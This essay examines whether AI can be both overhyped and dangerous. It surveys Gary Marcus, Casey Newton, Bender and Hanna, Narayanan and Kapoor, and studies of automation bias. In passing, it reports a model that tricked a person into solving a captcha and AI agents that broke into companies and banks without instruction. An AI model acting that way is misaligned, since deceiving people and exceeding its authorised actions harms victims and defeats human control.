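# Can current AI be both overhyped and dangerous?

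## The charge of contradiction and Gary Marcus's reply

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) believe both that companies and journalists exaggerate what it can do and that it is already doing serious harm. Their opponents call this a contradiction, arguing that if AI is so weak, there is little to fear from it. The critics reply that a weak system can do a lot of damage when it has access to the wrong things or when people trust it too much. The argument became prominent after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is mostly about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

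A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. This ability underlies chatbots, which answer questions and write essays or computer code, and "agents", which are models with access to other software and permission to carry out tasks on their own. The same models also produce false statements as fluently as true ones, an error called hallucination. "Generative AI" is the wider category, which also includes programs that make images, sound and video.

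Calling AI overhyped means saying that people exaggerate what it can do, whether it can do a lot or a little. Calling it dangerous means saying that it is likely to cause serious harm as people actually use it, whether by failing or by working. This is broader than existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and many people who think AI is dangerous do not expect it to kill everyone.

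Much of the quarrel has centred on Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. He has criticised neural networks, which underlie language models, since 1992. He became widely known in 2023, when he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both urged politicians at a Senate hearing to consider regulation (*Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, The Star, 2025). In the autumn of 2026 he argued within six weeks that AI was both dangerous and overhyped. On 5 October he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost human lives (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). On 13 November he wrote that generative AI still fell short of its sellers' claims and that its financial bubble seemed to be bursting (Marcus, *The great Generative AI unraveling*,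 2026).

### Casey Newton's two camps

The technology journalist Casey Newton made the best-known version of the charge in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He had just attended a conference in Berkeley, where he was struck by the gap between people who criticise AI from outside, in newsletters and on social networks, and people who work on it or study it. He wrote that the outsiders believe AI "is fake and sucks", while the insiders believe it is "real and dangerous", and he sided with the insiders. He specified that by "AI" he meant generative AI and the language models behind it.

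As evidence that AI is real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in the following year. He argued that investors, though often wrong, are right on average. He also kept a file of surprising uses of AI, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. Skeptics, he said, reason that language models only predict words and so cannot reach superintelligence, that making them bigger brings less and less improvement, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore never earn its money back. He associated this view with Marcus, who had called AI "wildly overhyped", but acknowledged that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

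Newton's main complaint was that skeptics focus on the floor of AI's abilities while engineers keep raising the ceiling. The floor consists of silly mistakes, such as a chatbot miscounting the r's in "strawberry" or passing on an Onion joke about eating rocks as advice. The ceiling is the best that the systems can do, and Newton thought the harm was growing with it. He quoted Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, who had seen hostile attempts on the company rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. This is weak evidence for a rising ceiling, because the figures do not separate the attempts that used AI from the rest, and a sevenfold rise could come from many more people using ordinary tools.

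For the history, Newton turned to the blogger Scott Alexander, who described a repeating cycle in *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022. A new model appears and does amazing things. Somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows it failing at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them easily, and the objectors look for slightly harder ones. To test this, Alexander took nine prompts that had defeated GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and tried them on a later version of its successor, GPT-3. GPT-2 had added one trophy to two and got five, while the newer model got three. The newer model passed between five and seven of the nine prompts, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander also tried six prompts that had defeated the original GPT-3, and scored the newer version four and a half out of six. He tested a similar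 question alongside each prompt to check that OpenAI had not simply patched in the published examples.

Marcus answered a day later, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He granted that the models had improved and were now more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he argued that they still made the same general kinds of error in physical and social reasoning and in keeping track of objects, because they had no internal model of the world. His co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, pointed out that Alexander had rerun only questions that the older model got wrong, so his test could detect improvement but not backsliding. The point is fair, though it does not explain away the improvement. Alexander had also been careful to say that his results did not prove Marcus wrong about true intelligence, only that each published failure was soon out of date.

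### "Mediocre AI"

By the time Newton wrote, Marcus had been answering the charge of contradiction for well over a year. In March 2023 he surprised some people by amplifying the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI might kill everyone, and they speculated on Twitter about what Marcus believed. He replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He still saw language models as an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. His near-term worry was about what he called "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but in use everywhere.

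Marcus argued that the danger of an AI system depends on its access. People of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble in history when they had the power to, he observed, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. Language models had done little damage as laboratory curiosities, but by the time he wrote, criminals knew about them and companies were connecting them to the outside world. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. OpenAI had reported that a model tricked a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and the European police agency Europol had warned that such models would make online fraud faster and more convincing.

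The word "mediocre" covers two different dangers here, since it describes a system good enough to fool people but too poor to deserve their trust. A model can do harm by failing, as when it hallucinates while running somebody's software, or by succeeding, as when it talks a stranger into solving a captcha. These dangers change in different ways as the systems improve.

Marcus's reply to Newton in December 2024, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, appeared within a day or so and was much angrier. He called the choice between "fake and sucks" and "real and dangerous" a false dichotomy, because a stupid AI that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda, and an AI that hallucinates can still end up choosing targets for weapons. AI is of course real, he wrote, and he uses speech recognition, satellite navigation and web search almost every day.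 But he called language models "wildly overrated" and said they do not deliver what their makers promised. He argued that they are already dangerous despite their limits, through deepfakes, propaganda, covert racism, and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing. Marcus also denied believing that superintelligence may never come, and said he expects AGI to arrive, but not soon and not from language models alone.

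Other critics sided with Marcus. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, an academic who writes about the technology industry, distinguished two ways a technology can go wrong. It may work as intended but have unexpected results at a larger scale, or institutions may build it into important systems while it is still flawed. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to locate gunfire. Police departments spent millions on it, but by Karpf's account its error rate was never low enough for them to rely on it. The technology critic Paris Marx wrote in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* that AI "can both suck and be dangerous". Marx disagrees with Marcus about the future of AI, and regards AGI as a science-fiction dream of technology executives. That they still share this position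 suggests it does not depend on a forecast.

### Whether the two claims conflict

AI is overhyped if it can do less than its promoters promise. How dangerous it is depends partly on its ability, but also on what it can reach and how far people rely on it, so neither claim determines whether the other is true. A sugar pill presented as a cancer cure is overhyped and dangerous despite having no ability at all. A very capable system can be both too. Karpf reports that Altman promised his company's AI will "solve all of physics", and a system could write excellent software and break into banks yet still fall far short of that. As long as the promises exceed what the product can do, both claims can be true at any level of ability.

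Improving a tool does not necessarily make it less dangerous either. Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. Its users know this and check its work, catching 90% of the errors, so 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of its answers are uncaught errors. A better tool then replaces it and is wrong only 3% of the time, but its users relax and catch just 30% of the errors. Now 0.03 × 0.70, or 2.1%, of the answers are uncaught errors, so the harm has more than doubled even though the error rate has fallen by more than two thirds. To keep the harm from rising, users would have to catch at least two thirds of the new tool's errors.

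The hypothetical users overtrust the system, meaning they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists call one form of this automation bias. The arithmetic shows only that a better tool can do more harm. It would take experiments to find out whether real people cut back on checking this much. If they check as much as before, the better tool is safer.

The example also covers only harm that comes from mistakes, such as false medical advice. Other harms require the system to have some skill, and how much varies. Phishing, in which a fraudster's message tricks someone into giving up a password or money, requires only modest skill, as do deepfakes. The system doesn't have to be reliable, because the fraudster can discard the bad attempts and send the good ones. Autonomous hacking requires a very capable agent, since it must find a weakness in a company's software, break in and move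 through the network with nobody directing it.

On this view, Newton's floor and ceiling both matter because they are relevant to different harms. Someone who considers only the floor will anticipate false medical advice but may miss the hacking agent, while someone who considers only the ceiling may make the opposite mistake.

People who call AI both overhyped and dangerous contradict themselves only if they deny an ability that the harm they fear requires. Someone who says that chatbots produce nothing but nonsense can consistently fear bad medical advice, but not that chatbots will break into the power grid unaided. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon argues that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna need "incompatible premises" to say both that language models do not work and that these models are taking people's jobs. Whether they contradict themselves depends on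 whether a machine must do a job well to displace the worker, or whether it is enough that an employer thinks it can.

On 24 October 2026, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed the harms he held against generative AI, and his list is good material for the test. He did not sort the harms, so the table groups them by the ability each one requires.

| Harm on Marcus's list | What the system must do | Does Marcus deny that it can? |
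|---|---|---|
| Deepfake pornography | Produce a convincing image | No |
| Phishing and disinformation | Write fluently and in bulk, true or not | No |
| "Cognitive surrender", in which people hand their thinking to the machine | Sound right often enough to win trust | No; he complains that it is often wrong |
| Governments' influence on models' answers | Answer ordinary questions with a slant | No |
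| Surveillance | Sort large amounts of material, mistakes included | No |
| Harm to artists and writers from the copying of their work | At most, turn out work that buyers accept | No |
| Lost jobs | Do much of a worker's job dependably | In part, and he calls the losses smaller than some expected |
| Damage to the whole economy | Earn less than investors paid for | No; he expects it |
| The wave of hacks in October 2026 | Find and exploit weaknesses in software | He called the threat overblown in April |

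Most of the harms on the list clearly don't require highly capable AI. The economic harm even depends on AI being overhyped, since investors lose their money only if the product disappoints them. The list omits human extinction, which would require the most capable AI, and Marcus had spent part of September arguing against forecasts of it.

Hacking is the hard case for Marcus's reply. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose apparent skill at hacking alarmed the press. Marcus responded with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the testers had made the job easier by switching off a layer of protection that real systems have, that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same, and that Mythos was only a little better than its recent predecessors. He called the result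 a proof of concept and denied that it was an immediate threat. Six months later he agreed with a software executive who had declared a "Code red", and his newsletter's front page carried a post about AI agents hitting American banks.

This looks more like a forecast that went wrong than a contradiction. In April Marcus denied that the danger was close, but he did not deny that AI had the ability to hack. His point about downloadable models implied that more people had access to that ability than Anthropic's announcement suggested. His older claim that language models lack any real grasp of the world is harder to reconcile with the danger. In 2022 he described the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as "zero qualitative change" and the output as "richer parroting". Anyone who said that of the agents of 2026 would have to explain how parroting gets through a bank's defences. Part of the explanation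 is that an attacker doesn't have to be reliable, since an agent that fails against nineteen targets and gets into the twentieth has succeeded. Marcus's complaints in November 2026 were in any case about poor reliability, poor obedience to instructions and poor returns on investment. An agent can be a dangerous hacker despite all three, and poor obedience makes it more dangerous. In August, for example, Brangham and Norris asked him on American public television about agents that had broken into another company without anyone telling them to (*Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*).

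### Complacency and failed predictions

Even if the two claims are consistent, Newton can still object to their effect on listeners. His title was about comfort, and he worried that people who repeatedly hear that AI is a bubble will not prepare for what it can do. Marcus found this outrageous and compared it to observing that Taylor Swift does not endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music. He added that skeptics are hardly known for comforting anybody, and in the same post he called for a global treaty on AI.

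Newton named nobody who had relaxed because of Marcus, so the claim about listeners is a guess, though a plausible one. Marcus's April post on Mythos was subtitled "No need to panic just yet". Further down, Marcus said the demonstration proved the need to get "our regulatory and technical house in order", but a reader who stopped at the subtitle got poor advice about the next six months.

Overstatement can also damage critics' warnings. The writer Danilo Campos, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with everyone who has found the tools useful. Critics can argue that AI is harmful without calling it useless. Masley, a blogger who defends the usefulness of chatbots, gives the examples of guns, alcohol and TikTok, which people can think are bad for society even though they offer something to their users.

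The other remaining complaint is that the skeptics keep being wrong. In his 2022 post, Alexander made a bet with a reader who doubted that image generators would soon learn to put the right objects in the right places. For Alexander to win, a program had to get at least three of five complicated pictures right by June 2025. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that several programs fell short before ChatGPT 4o succeeded in the last month. Alexander was right that the programs would improve, but it took longer than the months he had first guessed. Marcus had offered a different bet, that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same. The two men were closer than their readers supposed, since Alexander was saying that any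 particular mistake will go away and Marcus was saying that there will always be more.

Marcus's financial predictions have been poor so far. He suggested in 2023 that generative AI, at its then-current valuations, might come to a fairly swift end, and a year later that it would soon flame out. In November 2026 he admitted that the valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. In the same post he again predicted that the end was near, pointing to a 29% fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price over six months. Even if he proves right this time, a crash would show that investors paid too much but very little about what the systems can do.

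Karpf defends the skeptics by arguing that the enthusiasts have been wrong just as often. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf would judge a wrong prediction more harshly the more power there is behind it, which is a sensible rule for assigning blame but less useful for deciding what to expect. The models of 2026 do work far beyond anything in Alexander's tests, and someone who has repeatedly underestimated what AI could do will probably do so again.

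But if AI is more capable than Marcus thinks, that weakens his claim that it is overhyped, not his claim that it is dangerous. The gap between promise and delivery would be smaller, and harms that need high skill would be more likely. Marcus allowed for this in his reply to Newton, writing that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it".

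## The argument that hype itself causes harm

Marcus defends two compatible claims, that AI is overhyped and that it is dangerous. Other critics connect them, arguing that AI does harm partly because it is overhyped. In their view, people hand work to a system that can't do it because someone has convinced them it can. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors make this argument about language models and nearly everything else that companies sell as AI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it about particular products and exempt a good deal of AI.

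### From "Stochastic Parrots" to *The AI Con*

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models were getting too big. The largest had grown in about two years from a few hundred million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to 1.6 trillion. The paper covers the energy used in training and the prejudices that models absorb from the internet, but its most influential part is about how people read the text that models produce.

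A language model learns from text alone. It has access to what the paper calls form, which is the words and their order, but not to what anyone meant by them. Readers can't help looking for meaning. They form an idea of who wrote a sentence and what that person intended, even when they know nothing about the writer or there is no writer. The nickname "stochastic parrot" refers to the model's lack of access to meaning. "Stochastic" means random, and the paper describes a model as stitching together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

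Bender and colleagues expected this to cause two problems. Researchers would mistake high test scores for progress towards understanding and misdirect their effort. The public would trust the text because they are used to text that someone is accountable for. A machine translation, for example, can be fluent but wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the original language cannot tell. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after relying on such a translation.

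Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 in a dispute over the paper. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes her departure as a firing. Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a 2025 podcast episode, that she and her co-authors had worried about people who didn't know a machine had written what they were reading, but hadn't expected people to read it happily when they did know.

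Hype therefore matters more to the argument, because people who know they are dealing with a machine need some other reason to trust it. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna try to explain where that trust comes from and what it leads to. Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. She told KQED that hype depends on the fear of missing out, such as a manager's fear that competitors will get ahead. Bender added that workers often hear the hype from their bosses, some of whom believe it and some of whom may want an excuse for layoffs.

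The next step is to replace human work with AI output. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, Bender and Hanna predict that AI will make people's jobs a lot worse rather than take them. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, one of their fears was that producers would get a script from a chatbot and then pay a writer to fix it at the rate for rewrites, which is much lower than the rate for an original. Public services are at risk for a similar reason. A machine can cheaply imitate the words of a diagnosis or a lesson, so a government that wants to save money can offer the imitation to most people while those in power keep their human doctors and teachers. Bender and Hanna note that Greg Corrado, the head of health AI at Google, said he wouldn't want the company's medical model involved in his own family's care.

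Finally, nobody is held responsible for the mistakes. Bender objects to sentences such as "AI identified the suspect" because they leave out the people who built the tool and those who decided to believe it. The first chapter of *The AI Con* describes such a case. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after a search of 49 million photographs matched his driver's licence photo to a still from a video of a theft. The detectives didn't acknowledge their error until Williams held the still next to his face.

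Toronto used an AI tool to predict whether the water at its public beaches was safe. The tool's promoters advertised an accuracy of over 90%, but beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. Ethics Unwrapped (2025), a University of Texas blog, describes the case in a joint review of *The AI Con* and Narayanan and Kapoor's book.

Both figures could be true. Suppose the water is unsafe on 10 days out of 100. A tool that misses 64% of the unsafe days but is right about every safe day makes 6.4 mistakes, so it is 93.6% accurate. Calling the water safe every day would be 90% accurate. A city official who saw only the advertised figure would have had little reason to worry, so hype can do harm without anyone lying.

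These cases show that a bad tool is dangerous when people trust it. They are weaker evidence that hype caused the harm, because a city might buy a poor tool to save money, and careless detectives can arrest the wrong man without software. People trusted a percentage in one case and a photograph in the other, not fluent text, so the later steps of Bender and Hanna's argument don't require the first.

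### Narayanan and Kapoor's sorting of products

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) imagines a world where "vehicle" is the only word for all transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. The book argues that the word "AI" causes the same confusion, and it uses "AI snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as advertised.

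Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor call snake oil is predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to a person or what that person will do. Courts use it to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and employers use it to predict whether an applicant will be good at a job. Narayanan and Kapoor say it "often does not work at all". They rate generative AI much more highly and call its progress "genuine and remarkable", though they also find it immature, unreliable and easy to misuse.

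They doubt that better engineering will fix predictive AI, because the information it needs is often missing. For example, three defendants may be the same age, with the same number of past offences and the same number of relatives with criminal records. But one is full of remorse, one is innocent of the latest charge and one is eager to finish the crime. A tool that uses only their age and these two counts has to give all three the same score. According to the book, such tools are only slightly more accurate than guessing.

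People suffer when institutions act on the guesses anyway. An insurer's software estimated that an 85-year-old American woman would be ready to leave care in 17 days. The insurer stopped paying for her care based on that estimate, although she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help.

Buyers can't easily check sellers' claims. The first chapter of *AI Snake Oil* describes how two companies that sell hiring software, Pymetrics and HireVue, brought in outside auditors but let them examine only whether the software was biased by race or gender, not whether it picked good employees. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a random number generator would do well in such an audit because it works equally badly for everyone.

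The same chapter has a chart with harm on one axis and truthfulness on the other, so the book does treat exaggeration and harm as separate dimensions. The table below arranges some of its examples this way.

| | Little direct harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Works as claimed | Spell-check and autocomplete | Facial recognition for mass surveillance |
| Does not work as claimed | Faulty research on predicting civil wars | Software that accuses students of cheating with AI |

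Hype and danger are separate, but hype can make AI more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor write that hype leads to overreliance, for example when an organisation replaces its experts with a tool that could only have assisted them. They therefore agree with Bender and Hanna that hype causes harm with some products, but deny that all harm arises this way.

Facial recognition is their main example of AI that is dangerous because it works. They also discuss the arrest of Robert Williams, but blame the police more than the software, since the case against him relied partly on a security contractor who had not been present at the theft. They add that, according to the US standards agency, the technology's error rate fell fiftyfold in six years, to 0.08% in 2020. An accurate system lets a government identify people at a peaceful protest and punish them. Facial recognition also let Madison Square Garden,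 a New York concert venue, turn away a lawyer with a ticket to see Mariah Carey, because the venue had banned everyone at firms that were suing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are a little too quick to call errors by the police's software "minuscule". They compare six known false arrests with hundreds of thousands of searches, but this leaves out wrong matches that never led to an arrest and false arrests that never reached the news. They concede that grainy footage makes false matches more likely. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had thousands of false matches, and its employees wrongly accused customers of theft.

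In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument to the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do it. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. The essay also identifies test scores as a source of hype. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised information, which language models do well, and is a poor measure of the ability to practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easiest tasks to measure are the least like professional work, so people who watch test scores will keep overestimating AI's economic effect.

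They also say that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, which resembles Marcus's point about access. So AI can be "normal" and still cause harm. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the essay's case against aggressive AI safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The essay was still drawing replies in 2026, including *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, on the forum LessWrong, which suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong, and a year and a half is too short to refute a forecast about decades. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes a line from *AI Snake Oil* concluding that people should worry far more about what others do with AI than about "what AI will do on its own". That conclusion has held up less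 well, because by the summer of 2026 agents had broken into a company without anyone telling them to.

### The quarrel over the word "AI"

Both pairs of authors think the word "AI" misleads people, but they respond differently. Bender told KQED that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She said people have used it to raise money for "some magic do-everything technology" since the computer scientist John McCarthy coined it in 1955. She and Hanna want people to ask exactly what a product automates, refuse it if they can, and make fun of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather distinguish between kinds of AI. They want more AI like spell-check and say they are excited about generative AI.

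They also disagree about whether chatbots model the world. According to The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a review of *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor believe that chatbots form "internal representations of the world" during training. The Stochastic Parrots paper says that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a chatbot's seller may be exaggerating a real ability, but on Bender's view the chatbot doesn't have that ability.

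Sorting AI products is the better method for deciding whether to buy or ban a particular one, since no single verdict can cover both spell-check and a tool used to keep people in jail. But Bender and Hanna are right that the label "AI" helps sell products. A company with a useless hiring test benefits when a chatbot has just impressed its customers, even if the two programs have nothing in common. The story about vehicles illustrates much the same point.

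### Buyers who are not fooled

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer accept that the industry exaggerates, but they think critics spend too much time on it. They imagine removing all the hype and conclude that "hardly any problem would be solved". Propagandists would still have a machine that produces endless text and pictures, whether or not they are accurate. The police would still have facial recognition, and Blix and Glimmer say that even a perfect version would serve a racist system.

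Blix and Glimmer go further and argue that errors can be useful to the buyer. The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme uses AI to search for speech by foreigners that conflicts with American foreign policy, and then cancels their visas. If the government wants more deportations and less speech of this kind, false matches help with both, because people who can't predict who will be next keep quiet. Blix and Glimmer say they don't know whether officials believe the tool is accurate, and they don't think it matters.

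Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages is less convincing as a case against talking about hype. They say that an employer can hold down pay by threatening to replace workers with AI, whether or not the AI could do the work. But an empty threat works only if the workers believe it, so exposing the exaggeration would help them. Their comparison of AI to IKEA furniture, which is popular because it is cheap, is more convincing. A worker can still lose out when a customer who hasn't been misled by hype knowingly accepts worse work for much less money.

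The objection applies to some of Bender and Hanna's slogans more than to their book. They already make an argument about power in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, which lists who benefits from hype, including investors, employers who replace stable jobs with precarious ones, and those who want cheap automated systems in place of social services. Blix and Glimmer acknowledge that most people who talk about hype understand these connections.

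A reviewer in The New Republic makes a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor, who trace much of the demand for snake oil to struggling institutions, such as schools where overworked teachers buy cheating detectors that don't work. The reviewer argues that institutions that aren't struggling may also buy a tool "regardless of whether it works or not". American police departments have plenty of money, and border agencies want surveillance and deterrence, so telling them that a tool fails will not put them off. The reviewer also thinks the book nearly leaves out the military, although the US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958 and the CIA later used it to look for targets.

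This criticism is fair to the book's remedies but less fair to its analysis, which discusses governments that use facial recognition against protesters and says that worries about AI and jobs are often really about capitalism. Evidence that a tool is flawed also changes some decisions. One plan would have used AI to give kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, so the system would have discouraged people from looking after their kidneys. Its developers abandoned it after consulting patients and doctors. Regulators can also use proof that a tool fails. The US Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and it can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products.

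### Whether language models still fit the description

Bender and Hanna's argument can be consistent and still have a false premise. The Stochastic Parrots paper said that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This was a reasonable view of GPT-3, but by late 2026 agents built on language models were breaking into companies' networks. Either that isn't manipulating linguistic form, and the claim is false, or it is, and the claim rules out much less than readers of the paper would have supposed. Companies now also train models on images and on whether the models' code runs, not only on text.

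Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know what it can do and how often it fails. The claim that models understand nothing has turned out to be a poor guide to that, though it may still be true, depending on what understanding is. Bender also complained to KQED about "citations to the future", her name for excusing a product's faults by promising a better version. Customers should ignore such promises and pay for what a product does today, but people preparing for danger need to consider what later models might do. Anyone who considered only the existing models in 2025 would have been unprepared for the hacks of 2026.

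Much of the argument holds without the premise. People can overtrust any kind of system, and the tools in Toronto and Detroit were not language models. The claim about jobs doesn't require the tools to be useless either. Bender and Hanna write that image and text generators "perform well enough for careers to be cut short", which answers The Philosophical Salon's charge that they need incompatible premises.

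The claim about public services depends more on the quality of the AI. A government that replaces doctors with a chatbot cheats its citizens if the medical advice is bad, but if the advice becomes as good as a doctor's, people who could never get an appointment will be better off. Bender and Hanna would reply that care also consists of thought and relationships. They may be right, but that objection applies even to automation that works. Their point about accountability doesn't depend on quality, since a patient whose insurer stops paying because of a computer's estimate still needs a person who can explain the decision and reverse it.

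## What experiments, systems in use and incidents show

Marcus, Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor all say that people trust AI more than they should. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they take it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

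People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed a wrong answer about 80% of the time. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake alone, so the 14-point drop in accuracy compared with people working alone is a fairer measure. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of its advice was wrong.

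Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, a term Marcus included in his list of harms. Yet access to the chatbot helped on average. If half its answers were wrong, its users would get about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% without it. If people treated every chatbot the way they treated this one, a chatbot that is right a fraction *p* of the time would give them a percentage score of 31.5 + 39.5*p*. This passes 45.8 when *p* is about 0.36, so on these puzzles a chatbot could be wrong nearly two thirds of the time before its users would do better without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. But people were worryingly bad at telling good advice from bad, rejecting only 20% of the wrong answers they saw. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

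A chatbot's errors can mislead even doctors trained to evaluate its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI's output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases they affected, the drop on those cases was about twice as large. But every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether doctors do worse with a flawed chatbot than without one.

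Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did make that comparison, though without randomising. They had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the system was wrong but doctors thought one of its sources supported it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought no source supported it, they did so in 2 of 25. These numbers are small, and the mistakes that appeared to have support may have been harder to spot anyway. Still, links to sources are meant to help people check answers, and here they seem to have made some doctors less suspicious of wrong ones.

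Results like these depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Across 560 assessments, they dropped a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong one after good advice 29 times. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists became less accurate after seeing its advice in only 32 observations.

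People may also behave differently with a real patient in front of them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics, where doctors who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the assessment, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake in it.

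The experiments therefore support the claim that people overtrust AI, but not the stronger claim that overtrust usually makes them worse off. The example of the better tool with the careless users also depends on people checking less as a tool improves, and none of the experiments tested this.

### Sepsis, voting and breast cancer

Epic, whose software holds patients' records at many American hospitals, sold a model meant to help doctors catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital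 stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Epic's model was clearly overhyped, but doctors may not have overtrusted it. Wong and colleagues did not measure how doctors responded, and they may well learn to ignore a tool with that many false alarms. The hospitals are a better example of overtrust, since hundreds of them had installed the model with little independent evidence that it worked.

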